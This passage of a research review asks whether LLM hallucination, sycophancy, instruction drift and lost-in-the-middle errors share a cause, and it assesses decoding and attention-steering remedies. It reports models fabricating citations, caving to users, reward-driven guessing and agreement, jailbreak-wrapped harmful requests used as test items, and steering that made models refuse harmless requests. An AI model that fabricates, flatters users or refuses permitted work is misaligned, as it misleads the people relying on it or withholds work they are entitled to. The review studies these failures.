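Fabrication rates are much higher on a harder task. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it in full. The five models released in 2026 fabricated 35% of their replies, compared with 55% for all 26 models. A model writing a literature review can choose papers it knows well, but here it had to find one that fitted a particular sentence. In 50 of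 the passages, the removed reference was itself fabricated. The tests also ended in July, before the newest models in the Stanford study came out.

### Why trends mislead

General ability can make unrelated failures fall together. If two failures each have a correlation of −0.8 with ability and nothing else in common, they will have a correlation of 0.64 with each other (−0.8 × −0.8). In Prasad's study, the three smaller models were all several times as sycophantic as the three larger ones, and smaller models also tend to miss more in long inputs. Comparing models of different sizes would therefore produce a correlation even if the two failures had separate causes. Topaz and colleagues point out that newer models have a further advantage on citations because their training data extends later.

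Targeted training can instead make related failures diverge. In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made it markedly more sycophantic. The company explained, in an account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. A developer can also train directly against sycophancy, and *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) mentions a reward signal for that purpose. Neither kind of training has to change how well a model finds a clause in a policy.

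Training a model to decline also makes it harder to tell whether the failures rise and fall together. In the study by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10% of all requests, partly because it declined 52% of them. Of the replies that did give a reference, 21% were fabrications. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, hardly ever declined and fabricated 13%, so it did worse than Opus 4.8 across all requests but better when only replies with a reference are counted.

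Whether sycophancy appears to fall along with hallucination can depend just as much on the choice of sycophancy test. Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which measures whether a model abandons its answer after a rebuttal, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures excessive protection of a user's self-image. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), leading models scored so close to zero on older sycophancy tests that the researchers could not measure any improvement. On a ten-question sample from ELEPHANT, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 validated the user in 80% of replies, compared with 30% for people.

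A provider can update a model without changing its name, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) explains. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same access point, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. Two failures measured a few months apart under the same name may therefore belong to different models.

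Counts of errors in published work are a poor guide to how models are changing, because the counts also depend on how many people use the models. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated that papers from 2025 contained at least 146,932 references to works that do not exist. That number could grow in later years even if each new model fabricated references less often.

### What separate trends rule out

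Researchers can reduce these problems by comparing versions of one model at different stages of training. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) uses this method to test whether models fabricate references because they lack knowledge or because training rewards answers that look well supported. Some of its questions have no correct citation, so a model could not find one by knowing more. If fabrication on these questions rises after a training stage, that suggests that the training caused it. Researchers could use the same design to measure recall, instruction-following and sycophancy at each stage, counting refusals separately.

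If the rates of two failures moved in opposite directions in such a comparison, no single fault could be setting both. That would rule out the simplest version of the common-cause hypothesis, in which a model's neglect of context determines how often each failure occurs. Neglect could still contribute to both if training had changed what the model does after missing a fact, as Eliav's refusals suggest can happen.

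Caving on facts has become rarer while praise that follows the user's preferences has grown, so those two behaviours need at least partly different explanations. Missed facts, lapses in instruction-following and caving have all declined, but this doesn't show that they share a cause, because they would also have declined if newer models had simply become better at most things.

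## Could something else be the common cause?

An assistant that promises a 60-day refund may have used clause 9 well enough and still given the wrong answer. It might tend to give customers whatever they ask for, or its training might have rewarded confidence or agreement. These explanations are alternatives to neglect, and they need different remedies.

### Over-compliance

Over-compliance is a tendency to do what a prompt asks even when the result is false or unsafe. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, argue that hallucination is one form of it, in which a model invents an answer because it was asked for one. If they are right, the parts of a model that are active when it hallucinates should also affect how easily it gives in to a user.

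They searched for those parts among the neurons of the feed-forward layers in six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They asked each model trivia questions ten times over, and kept 1,000 that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without declining. Then they measured how much each neuron $j$ contributed to its layer's output $h$ while the model wrote the answer itself:

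$$\text{contribution}_j = \frac{\lVert h^{(j)} \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

Here $h^{(j)}$ is the part of the output that comes from neuron $j$. Gao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect false answers from these contributions, with a penalty that pushed most neurons' weights to zero. Between 1 and 35 neurons in every 100,000 kept a positive weight, and the researchers call these H-neurons. Using H-neurons, the classifier detected false trivia answers with 70–84% accuracy, compared with 56–68% using the same number of random neurons. It also worked on biomedical questions and, in five of the six models, on questions about things that do not exist.

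Next, the researchers multiplied the H-neurons' activations by factors from 0, which silences them, to 3 and ran four tests. They gave the models questions with false premises (about a cat's feathers, for example), passages containing false facts, and harmful requests wrapped in text designed to defeat safety training. In the fourth test, they replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Compliance generally rose with the factor in all four tests, though not always smoothly. The average slope was about 3.0 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the larger ones. If those are percentage points per unit, raising the factor from 0 to 3 increased compliance by only about 9 points in the smaller models and 7 in the larger ones.

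The test with false passages separates over-compliance from neglect. Amplifying the neurons made models follow the supplied text more, whereas a model that hallucinates because it neglects its context should follow the text less. Turning these neurons down might help the retailer's assistant resist the customer's claim of 60 days, but it might also make the assistant rely less on a policy that differs from most shops' policies.

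Gao and colleagues did not test instruction drift or vary the position of facts in a long input. Over-compliance could explain why Kruthof's models dropped the brief's constraints when a user asked for more novelty. But the brief was also a request, so the explanation is incomplete without a reason why the models would favor the latest one. Over-compliance doesn't explain why a fact is harder to find in the middle of a document.

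### Do the H-neurons hold up?

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. Detection still worked. They measured it by AUROC, the chance that a classifier rates a random false answer as more likely to be false than a random true one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Gemma's classifiers scored 0.81 on trivia, 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.63 on questions typed into a search engine.

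However, 19 of the 22 neurons that the method selected in Gemma across the three sets of questions correlated strongly with neurons it did not select. Repeating the selection on resampled data gave noticeably different lists, and no neuron appeared on all three. The method seems to pick a few neurons from much larger correlated groups.

Silencing the H-neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia by 2.4 points, from 49.6% to 47.2%, and MedGemma's on biomedical questions by 0.9 points. Cavus and colleagues take this as evidence that the neurons influence behaviour. But if the neurons caused false answers, we might expect silencing them to raise accuracy. Doubling their activity also lowered accuracy, so changing it in either direction seems to mildly damage the model rather than control how often it answers falsely. Gemma scored 48.2% when random neurons from the same layers were silenced instead,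 so only about one point of its loss seems specific to the H-neurons.

Accuracy is also the wrong measure for over-compliance, because the grading counted an admission of ignorance as a wrong answer. If silencing had made Gemma decline questions it used to guess at, it would have invented fewer answers, but its accuracy could not have risen. The replication also tested only question answering, not sycophancy, false premises or harmful requests, so it does not confirm the link between hallucination and giving in to users.

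Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found an even smaller effect when they silenced the neurons in three models. The rate of wrong answers changed by 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. They also found that detectors did poorly outside the field they were trained in, with the average AUROC falling from 0.78 to 0.56, and concluded that hallucination has no single neural signature. That conclusion is too broad, because their six fields included moral judgement, the sentiment of financial news and flaws in computer code, and they counted any wrong answer as a hallucination. Detectors did transfer between Cavus and colleagues' three sets of factual questions, with scores of 0.63 to 0.87. The signal may be common to failures of factual recall but not to every kind of mistake.

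H-neurons are therefore useful warning signs of false recall, but there is little evidence that they cause it.

### Rewards for guessing

Gao and colleagues found that their classifiers also worked on base models, and that chat training had changed the H-neurons less than most. This fits an older explanation in which hallucination begins with the training objective. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a proof of how that happens. Its central step compares writing a statement with judging whether a statement is valid. Under certain conditions, including reasonably well-calibrated probabilities, a base model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate as a judge:

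$$\text{rate of false statements} \gtrsim 2 \times \text{rate of misjudged statements}$$

Birthdays show why the judging error can be large. They follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks that the paper examines, nine mark answers simply right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, and declining earns nothing. The authors propose telling the model a confidence threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. For a model with probability $p$ of being right, the expected score is

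$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when $p$ exceeds $t$. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points.

Models still often guess. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75% of wrong answers contained no hedge. When a question left out what it referred to and the models answered anyway, they were wrong 52% of the time, and only 27 of 471 such answers mentioned the missing information or stated an assumption. We would expect this from models trained to guess, but also from models that can't recognize when they lack the answer.

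Rewards for guessing explain closed-book hallucination well, where there is no passage to neglect. They can also combine with neglect. When an assistant misses clause 9, training that rewards guessing favours "30 days" over "I can't find the rule". But an assistant can also miss the relevant text without guessing, as the refusals in Eliav's tests showed.

Sycophancy does not fit this explanation. A right-or-wrong test gives no points for endorsing a user's wrong answer, so it should discourage sycophancy.

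### Rewards for agreement

The training account needs a second reward to explain sycophancy, and the usual candidate is human approval. People often prefer well-written replies that agree with them. Reward models learn from people's choices and then score a chatbot's replies during training, so they pick up the same preference. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes a similar argument about hallucination, that annotators often favour confident, fluent answers over hedged ones and the reward model learns this preference too. Human approval might therefore be one source of both failures.

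The evidence that preference tuning is to blame is weaker than the popularity of that explanation suggests. When Yang and colleagues followed three open models through training, preference tuning raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. They also found a direction in each model's activations that separates sycophantic from non-sycophantic answers, and measured how strongly the training examples activated it. In all three models, the preferred replies in the preference data scored higher on this measure than the rejected ones, so that data does favour sycophancy. But examples from supervised fine-tuning scored about as high overall, and the models saw 7 to 43 times as many of them. In OLMo 3, the largest rise in agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came in a final training stage that rewards answers a program can check.

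None of this completely rules out human preferences as the common cause. Large language models wrote much of the fine-tuning text, and those models had themselves been preference-tuned. The direction is also an imperfect measure. The examples that scored highest tended to mention named people and contain words such as "glad" and "fun", so it may partly detect a warm tone.

### Are hallucination and sycophancy the same problem?

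*Epistemic Traps* makes the most ambitious case for a shared cause. It argues that hallucination and sycophancy are formally the same because in both, a model pursues a substitute for the real goal. In hallucination it pursues fluency instead of truth, and in sycophancy it pursues agreement instead of honesty.

Suppose that agreeing with a user earns approval with probability $p_S = 0.7$ and honestly correcting the user earns it with probability $p_H = 0.9$. A learner that kept a separate average for each would discover that honesty pays better. The paper assumes a learner that keeps only one number, $\theta$. It treats $\theta$ as the chance of approval for agreeing and $1-\theta$ as the chance for honesty, so it cannot represent a world in which both usually pay. If it agrees in a share $\pi$ of its replies, the value that best fits its experience is

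$$\theta^* = \pi\,p_S + (1-\pi)(1-p_H)$$

and it prefers to agree whenever $\theta^*$ is above 0.5. A learner that always agrees arrives at 0.7, infers that honesty would earn approval only 30% of the time, and keeps agreeing. One that is always honest arrives at 0.1 and stays honest. Either habit sustains itself. Honesty is the only lasting outcome when it earns approval more than half the time and agreement less than half.

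To cover hallucination, the paper relabels the two actions as a fluent falsehood and a less polished truth. The same result follows because the equations are the same, so the paper assumes the equivalence rather than discovering it. One could relabel the actions again as "skip the clause" and "cite the clause" and prove the same thing about the retailer's assistant. The mathematics doesn't require agreement and fluency to share one $\theta$ or one source of reward, so a developer might correct one and leave the other untouched.

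The single number is also hard to justify. Preference tuning compares a better and a worse reply to the same prompt, so a model trained on both should learn which one is rewarded.

The paper does report experiments on six models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2. In each of 50 rounds, a model chose whether to agree with a user's factual error or correct it, with its ten most recent choices and rewards listed in the prompt. The researchers varied how likely each choice was to be rewarded. As the theory predicts, models settled reliably on correcting users only when correction was usually rewarded and agreement usually wasn't, and they switched back and forth when neither was rewarded often. But a much simpler rule, repeating a choice after a reward and switching after a failure, would produce a similar pattern. The models also learned from rewards in the prompt while their weights stayed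 fixed, and training may affect them differently. The researchers also used a single set-up, built around mistaken users, to represent both failures.

If the theory is right, a model could process all of its context and still be sycophantic or hallucinate, so changing its attention would not help.

### Character traits

The common cause could also be something like a model's character. Persona vectors, introduced in 2025, are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. To find one, researchers prompt the model to show a trait and to suppress it, then take the difference between the average activations, much as Pandey did for wrong and right opinions. Steering the model along that direction makes it show the trait. If training moved a model along such a direction, its behaviour would change across many conversations, regardless of their length or where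 the relevant facts appeared.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) tracked four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) in OLMo 3 7B. Usable vectors for these traits appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from the base model still steered the finished chatbot. Like the H-neurons, these vectors seem to originate in pretraining rather than chat training.

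*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) found that steering two models with vectors for roles such as a sceptic or a judge rivalled the effect on sycophancy of a vector built for that purpose. This suggests that agreeing with users is tied to broader features of a model's character. Steering is limited evidence, though, because a vector can produce a behaviour that the model normally generates by other means, as Jain and colleagues found for three modes of sycophancy.

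A shared cause would be more convincing if training on one trait shifted another. Something like this does happen: in what researchers call emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it misbehave much more widely. But Moskvoretskii and colleagues' traits did not move as a block. Evil reached full strength early in pretraining, while humour had barely emerged by the end. Supervised fine-tuning then weakened the effect of steering only for impoliteness, and preference tuning weakened it for evil and sycophancy. (These figures measure how well steering works, so they don't contradict Yang and colleagues, who found that OLMo 3 became slightly more sycophantic at the same stage.)

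Neither finding connects sycophancy to hallucination, which was not one of the four traits. An experiment could test for a connection by training a model only on sycophantic replies, then asking it factual questions that include no user opinion and counting how many answers it made up. If that number increased, neglect could hardly be the reason, because the prompts would contain no relevant context to neglect.

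Character might contribute to drift, since *The Assistant Axis* found that emotional conversations moved models away from their usual assistant pattern. But character cannot explain why a model finds a clause on the first page of a document and misses the same clause on the tenth.

### Which failures can each explanation cover?

Phan (2026), an independent researcher, suggests in *Uncertainty Collapse in Post-Trained Language Models* that sycophancy and fabrication both begin when a model is uncertain. In Phan's account, training has penalised hesitant replies, so the model commits to a confident opening and then builds on its own words. Each next word becomes nearly certain, although the model would give a different answer if asked again. Phan says the core predictions are untested. Guo and colleagues' results count against uncertainty as the whole cause of sycophancy, because the models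 they tested often switched to a wrong answer on questions where a model's earlier answers had all agreed.

In the table, "some evidence" means that experiments, data or a proof support the link, and "possible" means that the mechanism could produce the failure but the studies discussed so far do not show that it does. None of the rival explanations accounts for the lost-in-the-middle effect, and no single row covers all the failures.

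| Proposed cause | Instruction drift | Lost in the middle | Contextual hallucination | Closed-book hallucination | Factual sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect of context | Some evidence | Some evidence | Some evidence | No | Possible |
| Over-compliance | Possible | No | Possible | Some evidence | Some evidence |
| Rewards for guessing | No | No | Possible | Some evidence | No |
| Rewards for agreement or confidence | No | No | Possible | Possible | Some evidence |
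| Pursuit of a proxy | No | No | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Character traits | Possible | No | Possible | Possible | Some evidence |
| Uncertainty collapse | No | No | Possible | Possible | Possible |

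## Does strengthening the influence of context reduce several failures?

Researchers can increase the influence of context on a model's output without retraining the model. Some methods change how the model picks each next token, and others change its attention while it runs. If neglect of context caused all four failures, both kinds of method should reduce all four.

### Adding influence to each next word

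In 2023, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding. It runs the model twice for each token, once with the context $c$ and once without it. The difference between the two log-probabilities is the contextual influence $I(y)$ on each candidate token $y$, and the method adds a multiple of it to the ordinary score:

$$\text{score}(y) = \log p(y \mid c, q) + \alpha\, I(y)$$

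Suppose the retailer's assistant must either refuse or grant the lamp refund. It refuses 20% of the time without the policy and 40% with it. If $\alpha = 1$, refusing scores $0.4 \times (0.4/0.2) = 0.8$ and granting scores $0.6 \times (0.6/0.8) = 0.45$. Rescaled to sum to one, these scores give a 64% chance of a refusal, so the assistant is now more likely to make the correct choice.

Setting $\alpha$ to 1 doubles the weight of the text the second run leaves out. If that text is the customer's claim of 60 days, and the claim lowers the chance of a refusal from 80% to 60%, doubling its weight lowers the chance further, to 36%.

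Context Steering uses the same formula but calls the multiplier $\lambda$ and allows it to be negative. At $\lambda = -1$ the context has no effect. He et al. designed the method for personalisation, and 15 people rated film descriptions as more personal at higher values of $\lambda$. Extreme values can distort the content. In one example, at the highest value, a model told that the user liked comedies described *Blade Runner 2049* as having "campy" comic relief. At $\lambda = -3$, a model whose context mentioned the user's D− in school science described Newton's second law as a law about torque.

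Shi and colleagues' results come closest to what the common-cause hypothesis predicts, because one method, context-aware decoding, reduced two kinds of error. When documents contained an altered answer, LLaMA 30B gave that answer 38% of the time with the method and 10% without it. In another test, the model followed instructions to give a well-known saying an unusual ending, such as completing "Better late than" with "early", 51% of the time with the method and 26% without it. But the instruction came immediately before the saying, so this test provides little evidence about drift over a long conversation.

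Strengthening the influence of context on every answer also makes some correct answers wrong. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, tested six open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Context-aware decoding raised scores by 7.8 points when a passage contradicted the model's memory, but lowered them by 2.1 points when the passage agreed with it. The method favours words that the passage makes more likely, and a passage adds little to the likelihood of an answer the model already knew. Asked when the US hockey team won the Olympics, Llama 3.1 8B normally answered 1960, the year given in the passage. With context-aware decoding, it replied that the answer was "not provided".

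Lee and colleagues therefore boost two parts of the prompt separately: the passage, and the directive to answer from it. They measured each part's effect by replacing the passage with an unrelated one and the directive with its opposite. Changing the passage typically lowered the log-probability of the model's answer 22 times as much as changing the directive, so a single boost to both mostly boosts the passage. This difference doesn't show that the models neglected the directive, because only the passage contains the answer. When the researchers boosted the directive twice as strongly as the passage, scores rose by 7.2 points on contradictory passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones. The method roughly triples the computation.

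### Steering attention to a chosen passage

Attention steering changes a model's attention weights directly, as split-softmax does for the system prompt. Three general methods do this in different ways:

- **PASTA**, from *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (2023), changes only some heads, which researchers usually select beforehand by testing heads on sample tasks. In those heads it cuts the weight of every token outside the chosen passage, for example to 1% of its original value.
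- **SpotLight**, from Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, sets a minimum share of attention for the passage in every head and layer. If the passage has less, SpotLight multiplies its weights by the target share divided by the current one.
- **INSTABOOST**, from Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, multiplies the instruction's weights by the same number in every head and layer, whatever its current share.

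All three then rescale the weights to sum to one. For each method, the table shows the share of attention a passage would end up with in a head that the method changes.

| Method and setting | Starting at 0.2% | Starting at 2% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASTA, other text cut to 1% | 17% | 67% | 99% |
| SpotLight, 10% target | 9% | 9% | 50% |
| INSTABOOST, multiplier of 5 | 1% | 9% | 83% |

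SpotLight counters dilution most directly, because the passage keeps roughly the same minimum share of attention as the context grows. Venkateswaran and Contractor tested this with five-turn conversations. On average, accuracy at following instructions fell by 18.2% over the conversation without steering and by 9.3% with it. In a separate comparison, repeating the instructions at every turn reduced the drop from about 20% to about 5%, although overall accuracy was higher with SpotLight.

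SpotLight also helped on single prompts, where there was no earlier conversation to dilute the instructions. Across seven models, the average share of these prompts on which a model followed every instruction rose from 43% to 51% with SpotLight and to 44% with PASTA. In Xiang's experiments, too, extra attention helped even when dilution had not caused the failure.

Guardieiro and colleagues compared all three methods on Llama 3 8B. When the instruction was to express an emotion, the model succeeded 69% of the time with no steering, 82% with PASTA, 88% with INSTABOOST and 93% with SpotLight. On question answering, the model scored 62.5% with INSTABOOST, the same as with the instruction alone, and lower with the other two methods.

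Too much attention to an instruction can make a model neglect the user's question. In one test, a model had to sound sad while defining art. With SpotLight's target at 40%, it described its sadness and never defined art. In Venkateswaran and Contractor's safety tests, high targets led models to refuse more harmless requests, and two models steered with PASTA refused every harmless request in one test. INSTABOOST reduced relevance less in the two tasks where Guardieiro and colleagues varied the strength.

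Their theory explains why a boost may need to be large. In a simplified transformer, $m$ rules from the instruction compete with $k$ rules from the rest of the prompt. Multiplying the instruction's weights by $M$ increases the push that competing text needs to override it by a factor of roughly

$$\frac{mM + k}{m + k}$$

With one instruction rule against nine others, a multiplier of 5 raises that requirement by a factor of only 1.4. A much larger multiplier would protect the instruction better, but it could also stop useful facts from affecting the answer.

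*COMPASS* (Sahay, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) strengthens attention to the supplied documents only when a hallucination seems likely. A trained classifier estimates that risk from how much each attention head attends to the documents. When the risk is high, a feedback controller increases this attention in up to 16 heads per layer in the upper half of the model. Across four models and four tests, the rate of contextual hallucination fell by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points, a result the researchers call preliminary.

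These reductions fit the strong form of the hypothesis, in which low attention causes the error. The abstract describes finding and adjusting heads that underuse the context, but the published algorithm favours heads that already attend to the context more than others in the same layer. The method may therefore work by amplifying useful heads rather than correcting those that underuse the context, which would complicate the causal reading. Sahay and colleagues also warn that the method may do worse on very long inputs and in conversations of many turns, where neglect should matter most.

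### When the context is wrong

Most of these tests count it as a success when a model follows the text it is given. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, built TriState-Bench to measure what happens when the text is wrong. They first asked each model every question in three phrasings without context, to establish whether it knew the answer. They then tested three situations separately:

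- **Correction:** the model's memory is wrong and the passage is right.
- **Resistance:** the memory is right and the passage is wrong.
- **Agreement:** both are right.

Their analysis puts most of the decoding methods on one scale. If $p_0$ is the model's prediction without the passage and $p_c$ its prediction with it, the adjusted prediction is

$$q(y) \propto p_0(y)^{1-\tau}\, p_c(y)^{\tau}$$

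Setting $\tau = 0$ uses memory alone, and $\tau = 1$ is ordinary decoding. Context-aware decoding with $\alpha = 1$ corresponds to $\tau = 2$, which pushes the answer away from memory.

One way to limit the harm is to vary the boost. *CoCoA* (Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal, 2025) sets the context's weight at each token based on how much the two predictions differ, how much the passage reduces the model's uncertainty, and how far the leading token is ahead of the next. Jiang and colleagues' own method, Adaptive Regime Routing (ARR), boosts the context only when the passage makes the model more confident in its top choice. Otherwise it moves the answer back towards memory. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers from Llama 3 8B.

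| Method | Correction | Resistance | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 59.5 | 4.5 | 64.8 |
| Context-aware decoding | 21.8 | 0.8 | 21.3 |
| CoCoA | 31.3 | 1.0 | 30.0 |
| ARR | 75.0 | 33.3 | 76.8 |

Under ordinary decoding, the four base models in the study resisted a false passage only 1% to 5% of the time. For example, they answered "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, but "Lyon" when given a passage that named Lyon as the capital. These models hardly neglect text that is short and clear, and boosting its influence further removes what little resistance they have.

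Context-aware decoding also did badly when the passage was right. Much of the drop in accuracy seems to come from the form of the answers. Llama 3 8B tended to keep writing after giving the right answer, and Qwen2.5 7B cut answers short, as when "Greenland shark" became "Greenland". Exact-match grading marks both as wrong. Rambling after naming the right clause would still be a fault in a retailer's assistant.

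ARR resisted false passages much better, but it still failed at least two-thirds of the time in all four models. In Qwen2.5 7B, it also lowered correction from 89.5% to 85.8% and accuracy on an ordinary reading test from 60% to 48%, losses that the paper's summary plays down. Confidence is also an imperfect guide to truth, because a clear but false claim can make a model more confident, and ARR would then strengthen that claim's influence.

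Results for CoCoA are mixed. Khandelwal and colleagues report that it raised Llama 3 8B's average score on six question-answering tests from 60% to 72%, but Jiang and colleagues found it did worse than ordinary decoding. The two groups may not have tested the same method. Jiang and colleagues place CoCoA among the methods that push beyond $\tau = 1$, but its published formula never does. That formula lowers the context's weight as the conflict grows, although the accompanying text describes the opposite. Khandelwal and colleagues also used passages that were either correct or altered, and counted answers that followed the alterations as right, so their tests could not penalise a model for trusting the context too much.

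Even a passage that isn't false can make a model's answer worse. Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, collected questions that models answered correctly and confidently on their own, then added passages that gave no reason to change the answer. One model correctly answered that the United States normalised relations with China on 1 January 1979, but switched to 1978 when given a passage about an announcement that year. The open models they tested made such errors, and so did GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2. Their method keeps the no-context answer when the predictions with and without context nearly agree and the one without context is confident. It preserves answers the model already had, but in Lee and colleagues' tests its average gain over ordinary sampling was only about 0.2 points.

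### Sycophancy calls for the opposite change

None of the studies of context-aware decoding, CoCoA or ARR tested whether models give in to users. The resistance test is similar, because it presents a false claim to a model that knows the answer. Shapira and colleagues found that the same false claim changes models' answers whoever makes it, so if boosting the influence of context makes models less resistant to false passages, it would probably also make them more sycophantic.

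The same arithmetic can reduce sycophancy if it subtracts the user's influence. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy in Vision-Language Models*, tested this with models that answer questions about images. Their method rewrites a leading question in neutral terms, so that "Is there a dog in the image? It seems like there isn't" becomes a plain question about a dog. It then combines the scores from the two versions:

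$$\text{score}(y) = (1+\alpha)\log p(y \mid \text{neutral}) - \alpha \log p(y \mid \text{leading})$$

This is equivalent to Context Steering with $\lambda = -(1+\alpha)$, which makes the user's hint shift the answer in the opposite direction. In the refund example, the customer's claim lowered the chance of a refusal from 80% to 60%. With $\alpha = 1$, this formula raises it to 91%, so the assistant would be more likely to refuse than if the customer had said nothing.

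Zhao and colleagues report less sycophancy in all five models they tested, with no loss of accuracy on neutral questions. But every hint in their leading questions was wrong, so a model could get every yes-or-no question right by contradicting the user. That may be why the models often did better on leading questions than on neutral ones. The test can't show whether the method would also make a model contradict users who are right.

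He and colleagues (not the team behind Context Steering) address that problem by testing their selective attention steering on stubbornness as well as sycophancy. Their method suppresses some text and amplifies other text. This fits the weak form of the hypothesis, because suppression would be unnecessary if neglect alone caused every failure.

### Who chooses what to boost?

A selective boost requires identifying which text should be boosted. This is easiest for a system prompt, because its position is known and its author has authority. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) proposes boosting the system prompt with a form of contrastive decoding. The method compares predictions under the custom system prompt with those under a default such as "You are a helpful assistant", then amplifies the difference. The user's messages appear in both runs, so the method does not boost them directly.

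Finding the right fact in a document is harder. Venkateswaran and Contractor gave models questions with ten paragraphs, two of them relevant, and steered the models' attention to the supporting facts. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 50% to 55% on average. But the researchers knew which facts supported the answer, and a retailer usually won't know in advance which clause answers a customer's question.

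The retailer could instead boost the whole policy, but this might not help because SpotLight and INSTABOOST preserve the relative weights within the chosen text. If clause 9 gets 1% of a head's attention to the policy, it still gets 1% after the boost. Context-aware decoding can make the wrong answer more likely. If the assistant misses clause 9 and picks up only the general 30-day rule, the policy's measured influence favours a refund, and the method amplifies that influence. A general boost helps when a model has found the right passage but gives it too little weight, so it can't be relied on when the model has missed the passage.

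Emphasising the wrong text could be worse than emphasising none. Venkateswaran and Contractor leave the effect of emphasising unimportant or hostile text for future work. COMPASS always boosts the supplied documents, so a false document would gain influence along with a true one. It does not boost the question that follows the documents. This might reduce the relative influence of a claim the customer makes in the question, but Sahay and colleagues did not test this.

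The table summarises the results for each method. "Not tested" refers to the studies discussed in this section.

| Method | Reduced | Worsened | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding | Contextual hallucination in some tests; lapses in following a short instruction | Resistance to false passages; some answers that were already correct | Drift, lost in the middle, sycophancy |
| Context Steering | None of the four measured | Accuracy in isolated examples at extreme settings | All four failures |
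| PASTA | Some lapses in following instructions | Answers to harmless requests | Drift, lost in the middle, sycophancy |
| SpotLight | Drift over five turns; errors among distracting paragraphs | Relevance and harmless requests at high settings | Lost in the middle, sycophancy |
| INSTABOOST | Lapses in following instructions | Relevance, slightly | Drift, lost in the middle, sycophancy |
| COMPASS | Contextual hallucination | None reported | Drift, lost in the middle, sycophancy |
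| CoCoA | Errors with correct passages, in its developers' tests | Correction and resistance, in a later test | Drift, lost in the middle, sycophancy |
| ARR | Acceptance of false passages | Use of correct passages in some models | Drift, lost in the middle, sycophancy |
| Subtracting the user's hint | Sycophancy about images | None reported | Drift, lost in the middle, response to correct hints |

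No method has reduced all four failures, and most of the relevant combinations of method and failure are untested. The table leaves out closed-book hallucination because there is no relevant passage whose influence could be strengthened.

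## Do cleaning the context, retraining or new attention designs reduce several failures?

Other methods try to make the model better at identifying relevant text, rather than boosting text that someone has picked out. They have the model delete misleading text before it answers, train it to weigh passages differently, or change its attention mechanism.

### Deleting what misleads

System 2 Attention, a 2023 method from Weston and Sukhbaatar, has the model rewrite the prompt without the user's opinion or other irrelevant text, then answer from the rewritten version alone. With this method, the retailer's assistant would keep the policy and the purchase date but leave out the customer's belief about 60 days.

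Weston and Sukhbaatar tried this with LLaMA-2-70B-chat on three tasks. On trivia questions that included a user's opinion, accuracy rose from 62.8% to 80.3%, close to the 82.0% the model scored without the opinion. When the model commented on arguments that the user claimed to like, dislike or have written, its objectivity rose from 2.2 to 3.8 out of 5. The third task added an irrelevant sentence to school maths problems. In one problem about candy, the added sentence gave the number of books somebody had, and the model included the books in its sum. Rewriting raised accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3% when the added sentence was on the same topic as the problem.

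The paper claims gains in both factuality and sycophancy, but the trivia test measures both with the same number. A model that stops accepting users' wrong answers will automatically get more questions right, so the test does not show that the method reduces two separate failures.

The method works by removing text, which suggests that the model was distracted by irrelevant text more than it neglected relevant text. Removing a sentence leaves more attention for the others, but these prompts were short, so attention was not much diluted to begin with. A variant that gave the model both the original and the rewritten prompt is a better test of the two explanations. Its accuracy was 74.5%, about 6 points lower than with the rewritten prompt alone. The relevant text appeared twice, which should have helped a model that neglected it, but the restored opinion still misled the model.

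To rewrite the context, the assistant would have to copy out much of a 5,000-token policy before each answer, and it would lose anything it left out, as with Du and colleagues' method of reciting the evidence. Deleting the user's opinions also removes correct hints. When the user suggested the right answer, the ordinary prompt did better than a prompt with no opinion, and System 2 Attention lost that advantage.

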